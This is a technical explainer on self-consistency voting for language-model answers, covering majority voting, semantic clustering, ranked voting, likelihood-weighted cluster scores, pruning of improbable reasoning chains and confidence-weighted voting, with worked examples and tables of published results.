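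Bay and Yearick suggest a different guide, the effective number of answers, $1/\sum_c p(c \mid x)^2$. This is 2 for two equally likely answers and rises as the model spreads its probability over more answers. It is 2.9 for the running example, but three samples are too few to reliably distinguish probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, so this number is a poor guide when the leading answers are close.

### Winning with less than half the votes

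When the wrong samples are split among several answers, the right answer can win even if most samples are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer will almost always be the most frequent, given enough samples. If the wrong samples all gave the same answer, that answer would win by 60% to 40%.

In practice, the most frequent answer is often correct even when most samples are wrong. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on 500 problems from MATH. About 27% of single samples were correct. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, but more than half the samples were correct on only 20% of the problems. Therefore, on more than half of the problems that voting got right, most samples were wrong but disagreed with one another.

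At least one of the 256 samples was correct on 88% of the problems, so for 43% of the problems the model produced the right answer but voting didn't select it. The gap is smaller with a larger model and easier problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer at least once in 10,000 tries for nearly every GSM8K problem tested, and voting returned the correct answer for 87% of them.

### Questions on which voting hurts

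Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers the chance of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. A vote over all 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Even so, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

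The two results are compatible because the losses are smaller than the gains. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on six questions, where a wrong answer is more common, and 45% of the time on four others, where the right answer is the most common. Voting over many samples lowers accuracy to 0% on the six and raises it to 100% on the four. Average accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, even though the model does worse on six of the ten questions.

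There are also limits on how much voting can change the chance of answering a single question correctly. If the right answer isn't the most probable one, its probability is below 50%, so voting can lower that chance by at most 50 points. If there are four options and the right answer is the most probable, its probability is above 25%, so voting can raise the chance by almost 75 points. The largest losses in Bahuguna's data were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

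If all questions matter equally, the average is a better guide than the proportion of questions that got worse, so a high proportion isn't in itself a reason to avoid voting. For Qwen, though, the average gain is also doubtful, because it came entirely from 47 questions that Bahuguna had used to form the hypotheses. On the other 151, accuracy was 31.8% with either one sample or 64.

Bahuguna also tested whether early agreement shows when to stop sampling. If at least three quarters of the first eight samples agreed, the system returned their answer. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. This used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with almost the same accuracy as always voting over 64. So early agreement reduced the number of samples needed, but it did not identify the questions on which voting does harm.

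### Most probable wording and most probable meaning

A vote over meanings can differ from a single greedy answer even with unlimited samples. In this invented case, a model answers a question about what a clerk typed letters on:

| Output | Probability of the wording | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a typewriter" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "a computer" | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "a PC" | 0.25 | 0.60 |

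Greedy decoding returns "a typewriter", the most probable wording. Voting puts the other two outputs in one cluster and, with enough samples, returns an answer that means a computer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies this splitting of probability among wordings in multiple-choice tests and illustrates it with "computer" and "PC".

Sometimes splitting can't change the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition for this in multiple-choice tests, where each option appears in only one wording. If all other wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options, the same option wins however those wordings are grouped. In the table, the gap between "a typewriter" and "a computer" is 0.05 and "a PC" has 0.25, so grouping can change the winner. If the probabilities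 were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the gap would be 0.35 and "a typewriter" would win under both rules.

The difference grows with the length of the output. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a long text is very improbable even when every token in it is the most probable one at that step. If each token had a probability of 0.9, a 100-token chain of reasoning would have a probability of only 0.00003. Greedy decoding returns the answer from that one chain, while voting estimates the total probability of all the chains that lead to each answer. This probably explains much of voting's advantage on mathematics.

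### Voting on free text

Self-consistency checks whether final answers match exactly, so it needs answers such as numbers or option letters. For computer programs, researchers run each sample on the same inputs and group programs that produce the same outputs. For short factual answers, they group samples by entailment. Longer answers, such as summaries, are harder to group because two good ones rarely make exactly the same claims.

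In universal self-consistency, Chen and colleagues put all the sampled responses into a new prompt and ask the model to choose the most consistent one. This avoids grouping the responses and can work even when no two match. If a question asks for a list of names, for example, the model can choose the list whose names recur most often in the others. On the mathematics problems above, the method came within 0.7 points of ordinary voting in all four cases. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it raised PaLM 2-L's truthfulness score from 62.1 with greedy decoding to 67.7.

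The disadvantage is that the model has to compare many texts and keep a rough count. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from 8 to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which they attribute to long prompts and imperfect counting. The method also produces no cluster shares, so a system that needs a confidence score has to get it another way.

Latent Self-Consistency replaces the second prompt with a comparison of vectors. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, add six special tokens to the end of each finished response. The model processes these tokens using the calculations it has already stored for the response, and the average of its internal representations of them becomes a vector that summarises the response. The program then computes $S_{ij}$, the cosine similarity between the vectors of responses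 $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It returns the response with the highest score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}.$$

The exponential gives extra weight to close matches. Suppose one of ten responses has a similarity of 0.9 to three others and 0.1 to the remaining six, while a vague response has a similarity of 0.4 to all nine. The vague response has the higher plain average, 0.40 to 0.37, but the response with three close matches has the higher exponential score, 2.83 to 2.23.

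Training changes only the six special tokens. It pulls together the vectors of responses with the same final answer and pushes apart those with different answers. The labels come from the model's own answers, so no one has to supply correct answers.

Oh and Lee drew ten samples per question and tested three models on six short-answer datasets. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

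| Model | Ordinary voting | Universal self-consistency | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method surpasses ordinary voting on short answers, but in these results it does so for only one model, by 0.1 points. A variant that first estimates the size of the largest group reaches 72.8 for Llama-3.1-8B but does worse than the basic version for Qwen. The method's main advantage is that it also handles long answers. It adds at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7% to 18% for universal self-consistency. It needs access to the model's internal representations, which rules out most commercial models.

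Oh and Lee also checked how often each method chose a member of the largest group. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a random choice did so 64% of the time, universal self-consistency 72% and Latent Self-Consistency 94%. A small model asked to pick the most consistent response therefore does little better than chance.

Finding the largest group more reliably doesn't guarantee better answers. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama on TruthfulQA, Latent Self-Consistency chose from the largest group more often than universal self-consistency (94% against 87%), but its answers were truthful less often (48.8% against 50.6%). The larger model's choices probably depended on the quality of the responses as well as their agreement.

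### Ranked voting

An ordinary vote ignores what the model would have said second. Wang, Wang and Huang instead ask for a ranked list of answers in every sample and combine the lists with one of three rules:

- Instant-runoff voting removes the answer with the fewest first places and passes its votes to the next answer on each list, until one answer has more than half.
- The Borda count gives an answer points for its position on each list. With three answers, first place earns three points, second place two and third place one.
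- Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position, so first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and third place 1/3.

These rules can fix the split vote in the running example without merging clusters. Suppose the four "Paris" samples rank "Versailles" second and the Hall of Mirrors third, while the other six rank the two Versailles answers first and second, in either order, and "Paris" last.

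| Rule | "Paris" | "Versailles" | "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places only | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Instant runoff, last round | 4 | 6 | removed |
| Borda count | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.583 |

All three ranked rules return "Versailles". In the instant runoff, the two Versailles answers tie for last place, and in the table the tie-break removes the longer one. "Versailles" would beat "Paris" by the same six votes to four if the shorter one were removed instead.

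Compared with ordinary voting, mean reciprocal rank with eight samples raised average accuracy across six datasets from 62.5% to 65.8% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and from 71.4% to 76.7% for GPT-3.5. It also reduced ties on CommonsenseQA from 5.1% to 2.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, which includes worked examples of ranked answers. On a set of fill-in-the-blank questions, the ranked methods beat ordinary voting even when each list contained only one answer and there was no ranking to use. The benefit was much smaller for GPT-4-turbo, the strongest model tested, whose average rose from 86.9% to at most 87.4%.

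## Scoring each meaning with the model's own probabilities

A vote gives every sample the same weight, even when the model assigns one output a far higher probability than another. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates the samples, so a developer who can read them can use them with almost no extra computation. They can settle close votes, such as the four-to-three vote in the running example, but they can also favour an answer merely because its wording is easy to predict.

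### Length-normalised likelihood

Long outputs have low total probabilities whatever they say. Most scoring methods correct for this with the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\ell(s) = p(s \mid x)^{1/|s|},$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the output. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.45 also has a likelihood of 0.45. An eight-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of only 0.017, but its length-normalised likelihood is 0.6.

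Kuhn and colleagues interpret this correction as an assumption that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. They point out that this assumption can be wrong for a dataset like TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and a long answer is more likely to be a bad sign. Farquhar and colleagues used the correction because it worked in preliminary experiments, but noted that it has little theoretical justification.

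One weakness of length-normalized likelihood, the geometric mean of the word probabilities, is that the same claim can get very different scores in different wordings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.45. If it instead writes "The treaty was signed in Paris", with the same probability for "Paris" and 0.95 for each of the other five words, the score rises to 0.84, even though the extra words add no information about where the treaty was signed. Prompts that ask for short answers reduce this effect.

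### Seven measures

Lamb and colleagues compare seven ways to score a semantic cluster. Two come from earlier work and five are new. In the formulas below, $m$ is the number of samples, $n_c$ is the number in cluster $c$, and $\ell_i$ is the length-normalised likelihood of sample $i$. $S_c$ is the sum of the likelihoods in the cluster and $L_c$ is their product:

$$S_c = \sum_{i \in c} \ell_i, \qquad L_c = \prod_{i \in c} \ell_i.$$

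| Measure | Score of cluster $c$ |
|---|---|
| Count | $n_c$ |
| Summed likelihood | $S_c$ |
| Mean likelihood | $S_c / n_c$ |
| Bayesian | $(n_c/m)\, L_c$ |
| Tempered Bayesian | $\left[(n_c/m)\, L_c\right]^{1/\alpha}$ |
| Internal consistency | $S_c\, e^{-H_c}$ |
| Gibbs | $(n_c/m)\, L_c^{\alpha}$ |

The system divides each cluster's score by the total over all clusters, so the resulting shares add up to 1. It then returns an answer from the cluster with the largest share and uses that share as its confidence.

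Scoring each cluster by its number of samples is an ordinary vote. Summing the samples' likelihoods instead gives more weight to samples to which the model assigns higher probability, but larger clusters still have an advantage because their sums have more terms. Taking the mean removes this advantage by dividing the sum by the number of samples in the cluster.

The Bayesian measure follows the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the probability of the evidence. Here the prior is the cluster's share of the samples, and the probability of the evidence is the product of the likelihoods. The tempered version adds a parameter $\alpha$. Values below 1 concentrate more of the total in the leading cluster, and values above 1 spread it out. The Gibbs measure applies $\alpha$ only to the likelihoods, not to the prior. Lamb and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25 for both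 the tempered and Gibbs versions.

The internal-consistency measure starts from the summed likelihood and applies a penalty based on $H_c$, the entropy of the likelihoods within the cluster:

$$H_c = -\sum_{i \in c} q_i \ln q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\ell_i}{S_c}.$$

The stated purpose is to reduce the score of clusters whose members have different likelihoods.

### The running example with likelihoods

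Suppose each "Paris" sample has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.45, each "Versailles" sample 0.70 and each "Hall of Mirrors" sample 0.60. The summed likelihoods are $4 \times 0.45 = 1.8$, $3 \times 0.70 = 2.1$ and $3 \times 0.60 = 1.8$. Dividing each by their total, 5.7, gives the second row of the table.

| Measure | "Paris" | "Versailles" | "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" |
|---|---|---|---|
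| Count | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Summed likelihood | 0.316 | 0.368 | 0.316 |
| Mean likelihood | 0.257 | 0.400 | 0.343 |
| Bayesian | 0.089 | 0.559 | 0.352 |
| Tempered Bayesian, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.018 | 0.703 | 0.279 |
| Tempered Bayesian, $\alpha = 1.25$ | 0.120 | 0.521 | 0.360 |
| Internal consistency | 0.257 | 0.400 | 0.343 |
| Gibbs, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.204 | 0.444 | 0.352 |

Every measure except the count returns "Versailles", which is correct. But the confidence scores they give that answer range from 0.368 to 0.703, even though all are computed from the same ten samples.

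The correct result is partly due to length normalisation. If "Paris" is one token and "Versailles" is three, their total probabilities are 0.45 and $0.70^3 = 0.343$, so "Paris" is more probable under the model. "Versailles" gets the higher normalised score because a name made of several tokens usually becomes easy to predict after the first one. If the numbers were the same but the treaty had been signed in Paris, these measures would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

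### Which measures can change the winner

The results in this part and the next two follow from the formulas, and Lamb and colleagues don't derive them.

A cluster's summed likelihood is its number of samples times their average likelihood, so a smaller cluster can overtake a larger one only if its average is higher by a factor greater than the ratio of their sizes. For three samples against four, that ratio is 1.33. "Versailles" exceeds this, with an average likelihood of 0.70 against 0.45, a factor of 1.56. The Hall of Mirrors answer has a factor of exactly 1.33, so it ties with "Paris". For two samples against eight, the smaller cluster would need more than four times the average likelihood, so summing likelihoods mostly changes the result when the vote is close.

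The mean ignores size, so one sample with a likelihood of 0.91 beats nine samples that agree at 0.90.

The tempered measure always gives the same winner as the Bayesian one, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power keeps them in order. Its $\alpha$ affects only the confidence. In the Gibbs measure, $\alpha$ can change the winner. This measure reduces to the count at $\alpha = 0$ and is identical to the Bayesian measure at $\alpha = 1$. In the running example, "Paris" wins when $\alpha$ is below about 0.135, and "Versailles" wins above that.

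### How the Bayesian measure penalises agreement

Likelihoods are below 1, so every extra sample in a cluster makes the product smaller. Out of ten samples, a cluster of six with likelihoods of 0.5 each scores $0.6 \times 0.5^6 = 0.0094$. A cluster of one with the same likelihood scores $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, more than five times as much, because its prior is one sixth as large but its product of likelihoods is 32 times as large.

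Adding a sample with likelihood $\ell$ to a cluster of $n$ multiplies the cluster's score by $\ell(n+1)/n$, so the score rises only if $\ell$ is greater than $n/(n+1)$. This threshold is 0.5 for the second sample and 0.9 for the tenth. If nine samples agree and one differs, and all ten have a likelihood of 0.7, the measure selects the one that differs.

Because of the penalty, better clustering can also lead to a worse answer. Suppose the "Paris" samples in the running example had a likelihood of 0.60 instead of 0.45. While the two Versailles clusters are separate, "Versailles" scores 0.103 and beats "Paris" at 0.052. If the system merges them, the combined cluster of six samples scores only 0.044, and "Paris" wins.

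Bayes' rule avoids this penalty because every hypothesis must account for the same evidence. In this measure, each cluster accounts only for its own samples, so a cluster of six has six factors below 1 and a cluster of one has only one. The Gibbs measure has the same flaw, although a small $\alpha$ weakens it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the cluster of six scores slightly higher than the cluster of one, 0.075 to 0.071. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the single sample again scores higher.

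This may explain why Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions, measured before the system rejected any low-confidence answers, was lower when the Bayesian or Gibbs measure chose the answer. Lamb and colleagues show the drop in a graph but don't give exact figures or examine the cause. Qwen's fitted temperatures on this dataset are above 2, which should lower the likelihoods of the most probable answers and strengthen the penalty. The generous grading may also contribute, because a cluster with one sample gets one chance to match the reference answer, while a larger cluster gets up to four.

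### The internal-consistency penalty

If the $n_c$ samples in a cluster have equal likelihoods, $H_c$ is at its maximum, $\ln n_c$, and the penalty $e^{-H_c}$ is $1/n_c$. The measure then equals the mean likelihood, so the two rows in the running example are identical.

This conflicts with the description of the measure as one that reduces the score of clusters whose samples have different likelihoods. For a given size and sum, the formula gives the less consistent cluster a higher score. For example, if a cluster's two samples both have a likelihood of 0.5, the sum is 1, the penalty factor is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. If the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is still 1, but the entropy is lower, so the penalty factor and the score are both 0.72.

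The measure had mixed results. With Llama and a fitted temperature on TriviaQA, it had the lowest calibration error of the seven measures (0.033, compared with 0.049 for the count), but on Natural Questions it had the highest.

### Evidence from short answers

These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions after temperature scaling. The Brier score, like the calibration error, is better when lower.

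| Measure | Fitted temperature | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2.00 | 0.057 | 0.746 | 0.200 |
| Summed likelihood | 2.00 | 0.087 | 0.810 | 0.175 |
| Mean likelihood | 1.47 | 0.068 | 0.759 | 0.196 |
| Bayesian | 1.47 | 0.057 | 0.730 | 0.207 |
| Tempered Bayesian | 1.71 | 0.056 | 0.731 | 0.206 |
| Internal consistency | 1.47 | 0.118 | 0.746 | 0.208 |
| Gibbs | 1.71 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.199 |

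The fairest comparison is between the count and the summed likelihood, because both use temperature 2.00. Summing likelihoods instead of counting improves discrimination considerably but makes calibration somewhat worse. For Mistral, where the two methods also share a temperature, AUROC rises from 0.728 to 0.798 and the calibration error barely changes (0.055 and 0.053).

An AUROC in this table shows how well a measure's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, not how often the measure selects a right answer. Each measure is tested on the answers it selects, so the sets of answers differ. A measure could have a high AUROC partly because it selects more answers that are obviously wrong. Lamb and colleagues don't list each measure's accuracy, which a developer would need to choose between them.

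At the two conventional temperatures, the measures are almost interchangeable, with correlations above 0.9 for Llama on Natural Questions. With fitted temperatures, the correlations fall to as low as 0.65. Lamb and colleagues consider the count, summed likelihood and Gibbs measures the most effective overall, but find that the calibration method matters more than which of the seven measures is used. The Gibbs measure has lower starting accuracy on Natural Questions, so it seems better suited to scoring confidence than to choosing answers.

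### Evidence from reasoning problems

In the original self-consistency experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each of PaLM-540B's chains of reasoning by its probability. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Rule | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Count | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Sum of length-normalised likelihoods | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
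| Sum of total probabilities | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Mean of total probabilities | 56.3 | 90.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Mean of length-normalised likelihoods | 22.1 | 59.7 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

Summing the length-normalised likelihoods gave almost the same accuracy as counting. Wang and colleagues found that the normalised likelihoods of different chains were very close, so weighting by them hardly changed the vote. Their closeness also means that the model's probabilities did little to separate good reasoning from bad.

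Scoring clusters by mean likelihood did much worse than greedy decoding. The mean ignores cluster size, so when likelihoods are close together, a stray answer that appears once can easily beat one that appears 30 times. Long chains of reasoning produce many stray answers. The mean may be less harmful for short factual answers, where there are fewer clusters and their likelihoods differ more.

Total probabilities have the opposite problem. They can differ by many orders of magnitude between long chains, so one chain can outweigh all the others combined. Summing them is then similar to returning the most probable chain's answer, so accuracy on GSM8K was close to greedy decoding's.

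### Counting the same output twice

Adding up probabilities over random samples also counts the probabilities twice. A probable output appears more often among the samples, and it gets a larger weight each time it appears. On average, an output with probability $p(s \mid x)$ appears $m\,p(s \mid x)$ times in $m$ samples. If each appearance adds $p(s \mid x)$, the expected total for a cluster is

$$m \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)^2,$$

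whereas the probability of the meaning is the plain sum, without the square.

In the example from Kuhn and colleagues, the two wordings of Paris have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and London has 0.1. Suppose that in ten samples, the first wording of Paris appears five times, the second four times and London once. Adding the probability of every sample gives $5 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0.4 = 4.1$ for Paris and 0.1 for London, so Paris gets a share of 0.976 instead of $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$.

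Squaring can also change which meaning wins, because it penalises a meaning whose probability is divided among many wordings. If one meaning has five wordings with a probability of 0.12 each, its total is 0.60, and it should beat a meaning with a single wording at 0.40. But the sums of squares are 0.072 and 0.16, so the second meaning wins. Grouping by meaning was supposed to prevent this. Length-normalised likelihoods vary less, so they reduce the double counting but don't remove it.

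The alternative is to add the total probability of each *distinct* output once:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in U,\; s \in c} p(s \mid x),$$

where $U$ is the set of different outputs among the samples. In the Paris and London example this gives exactly 0.9 and 0.1. The estimate has to use total probabilities, because length-normalised likelihoods of different outputs don't add up to 1.

The estimate omits outputs that were never sampled, so it is usually too low. The shortfall is largest for long answers with many wordings. Suppose the three Hall of Mirrors samples in the running example are different eight-token sentences, each with a per-token likelihood of 0.6. Each adds only 0.6^8 ≈ 0.017. The Versailles answers make up six of the ten samples, but their merged total is 0.343 + 0.050 = 0.393, less than the 0.45 for "Paris".

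Beam search can reduce the shortfall because it searches for probable outputs directly instead of relying on random sampling to produce them. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) found that beam search produces fewer duplicates than random sampling and covers more of the model's total probability. However, the beams are not random draws, so the fraction of them that share a meaning would not estimate that meaning's probability.

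### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate two reasons why a confidence score can be wrong. Let $p$ be the model's true probability of giving an answer, $\hat p$ the estimate from the samples, and $I$ a number that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the estimate is unbiased, the expected squared error is

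$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - I)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big]}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(p - I)^2}_{\text{model error}}.$$

Estimation error comes from too few samples. Model error remains even with unlimited samples, because the model assigns a probability below 1 to a right answer or above 0 to a wrong one.

For counting, the estimation error is $p(1-p)/m$. If the model's true probability for "Versailles" is 0.3, ten samples have an estimation error of 0.021 and a model error of $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$. Drawing 100 samples would lower the estimation error to 0.002 but leave the model error, which is nearly all of the total, unchanged. Estimation error can still change which answer is chosen, because the choice depends on small differences between clusters.

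Adding up the probabilities of distinct outputs can reduce estimation error much faster. Once an output has appeared, its probability is known exactly, so the only remaining error comes from outputs that haven't appeared. If an answer has a total probability $p$ divided equally among $k$ different outputs, the chance that a particular one is still missing after $m$ samples is

$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{k}\right)^m.$$

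This falls exponentially as $m$ grows, whereas the error of counting falls only in proportion to $1/m$.

How much that helps depends on $k$. If "Versailles" has a probability of 0.3 and only one wording, the chance that ten samples miss it is 0.028. The expected squared difference between the estimate and the true probability is then 0.0025, about an eighth of what counting gives. But if the answer follows a chain of reasoning, and a thousand equally likely chains lead to it, ten samples will find about three of them. The estimate is then about 0.0009 instead of 0.3, and the squared difference is 0.089, four times what counting gives. The error still falls exponentially with more samples, but it takes about 2,300 samples to halve the chance of missing a particular chain.

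Removing duplicates makes no difference for long chains either, since nearly every chain is different. The sum over distinct outputs is then the same as the sum over all samples, so it also tends to favour answers that the model reaches by a few very probable routes.

The decomposition also needs care for this method, because it holds only for unbiased estimates and a sum over distinct outputs is biased downwards. The full error has a third term,

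$$2\,(p - I)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p - p],$$

which is zero for counting but not here. Zhou and colleagues include it in what they call the estimation error. For a wrong answer, their formula therefore gives a negative value, which an average of squares can't have. The negative value reflects a real effect: giving a wrong answer too low a probability brings the confidence closer to the truth.

### Removing improbable chains

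Zhou and colleagues turn this analysis into a method called Reasoning-Pruning Perplexity Consistency:

1. Draw the samples and record the probability of each chain of reasoning.
2. Fit two overlapping distributions to these probabilities, one for a high group and one for a low group. The method uses Weibull distributions, a flexible family for positive numbers.
3. Keep a chain if it more likely belongs to the high group, or if its probability is at least the average. Discard the rest.
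4. Add up the probabilities of the remaining chains for each final answer and return the answer with the highest total.

The formula in the paper adds each distinct chain once, but the pseudocode adds every remaining sample, including duplicates. The duplicates matter little for long chains, but they would bring back the double counting for short answers.

The theory and the experiments probably also use different probabilities. The theory uses a chain's total probability, which is close to zero for a long chain. In the experiments, the calibration error reaches 89 percentage points for the single most probable chain on a dataset where that chain is right 6% of the time. The confidence scores there must have been near 95%, which fits a length-normalised likelihood instead.

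The main test used InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, a model trained for mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found the number of samples at which ordinary voting was most accurate, then looked for the smallest number at which their method was at least as accurate.

| Dataset | Samples for the best vote | Samples needed with probabilities only | Samples needed with probabilities and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
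| MATH | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 112 | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 128 | 64 (doubtful) | 48 |

The full method needed 50% to 71% fewer samples. Without pruning, the method clearly reduced the number of samples only on MATH. The AIME entry is doubtful because the paper lists its accuracy as 9.00%, below the 9.40% it was supposed to match. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from discarding improbable chains, not from the faster convergence that the theory predicts. The figures may also overstate the practical benefit, because voting accuracy usually flattens out well before its peak, so a vote over fewer samples might have been almost as accurate.

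In the proof for pruning, the ideal threshold is the model's probability of giving the correct answer, which nobody can calculate without knowing that answer. The method uses fitted distributions as a practical substitute, but the proof doesn't cover them. If the model assigns a low probability to the correct reasoning, pruning will remove it.

Accuracy gains varied widely between models. The tests used 64 or 128 samples for the first two models and 16 for the third, which was trained to reason at length before responding.

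| Model | Dataset | Most probable chain | Vote | Probabilities and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | MATH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | MathOdyssey | 27.4 | 28.3 | 31.6 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | OlympiadBench | 7.3 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B | AIME | 6.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | MATH | 42.5 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | MathOdyssey | 22.3 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
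| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | OlympiadBench | 5.9 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B | AIME | 3.4 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MathOdyssey | 60.0 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OlympiadBench | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 72.9 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

For DeepSeekMath-RL, the method is hardly better than a vote. For the reasoning model, it gains six points on AIME, where even the single most probable output beats the vote. Zhou and colleagues calculated that model's probabilities from the final response alone, without the reasoning before it. A final response is shorter and states the conclusion, so its probability may be a better predictor of whether the answer is right than the probability of a long chain of reasoning.

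### Access to token probabilities

All these methods except the count need the probability of every token in every sample. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can calculate these probabilities. Lamb and colleagues remove any text after the first direct answer, then run the model once more over what remains. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The scoring is also fast. For 128 samples, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.036 seconds per question for their method and 0.006 for a vote.

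Users of a commercial model can score meanings with token probabilities only if the provider returns them. GPT-4 did not give output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues tested it, so they counted how many sampled answers had each meaning instead. Users without token probabilities can do the same, or prompt the model to rate its own answers.

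## Weighting each vote by the model's judgement of it

A developer can ask the model whether each sampled answer is right and weight that answer's vote by the reply. This measures something different from the answer's likelihood, which can be high just because the wording is predictable. In the running example, this weighted voting can return "Versailles" without merging any clusters if the model rates the Versailles answers sufficiently higher than "Paris".

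### Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency

Taubenfeld and colleagues call their version of this Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, or CISC:

1. Draw $m$ samples, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and obtain a confidence score $c_i$ for each one.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}.$$

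3. Add up the weights of the samples that give the same answer, and return the answer with the largest total.

They tried four kinds of score. One is the length-normalised likelihood, which needs no further prompt. For the other three, the program adds a short request to the end of the finished output. In two of these, the model rates its confidence, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. The last, known as P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "1" when asked for a 0 or a 1. The request adds about 20 tokens to read and one to write, while a chain of reasoning usually has hundreds, so scoring takes little extra computation if the software can reuse its stored calculations for the chain.

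Good weights can save many samples. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a plain vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy. A weighted vote would need fewer than ten if right samples counted twice as much as wrong ones.

### The temperature of the vote

$T$ is separate from the decoding temperature $\tau$, which changes the token probabilities while the model writes the samples. $T$ only affects how the finished samples are weighted, so a developer can try many values without generating new samples. A very large $T$ makes all weights nearly equal, as in a plain vote, and a $T$ close to zero gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring sample.

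Suppose each "Paris" sample in the running example has a score of 0.5, each "Versailles" sample 0.8 and each "Hall of Mirrors" sample 0.7. At $T = 1$, the totals before normalising are $4e^{0.5} = 6.60$ for "Paris" and $3e^{0.8} = 6.68$ for "Versailles". "Versailles" therefore wins narrowly at $T = 1$, but "Paris" wins at $T = 2$.

| $T$ | "Paris" | "Versailles" | "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" |
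|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.697 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.346 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.307 |
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

If all samples in a cluster have the same score, a smaller cluster overtakes a larger one when $e^{d/T}$ exceeds the ratio of the larger size to the smaller, where $d$ is the smaller cluster's score minus the larger's. Here $d$ is 0.3 and the ratio is 4/3, so "Versailles" wins for any $T$ below 1.04. At $T = 1$, scores between 0 and 1 can make one sample count at most 2.72 times as much as another, so a cluster three times as large as another always beats it.

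The right $T$ therefore depends on the scale of the scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, a sample rated 90 has about 22,000 times the weight of one rated 80 at $T = 1$, so the few highest ratings decide the vote. This probably explains why weighting by the 0-100 rating at $T = 1$ did worse than a plain vote, by 1.4% with ten samples and 2.6% with 30. With a fitted $T$, it did slightly better than a plain vote. P(True) values, by contrast, lie close together and need a low $T$ to separate them. Taubenfeld and colleagues fitted $T$ separately for each model and kind of score, using 10% of their questions.

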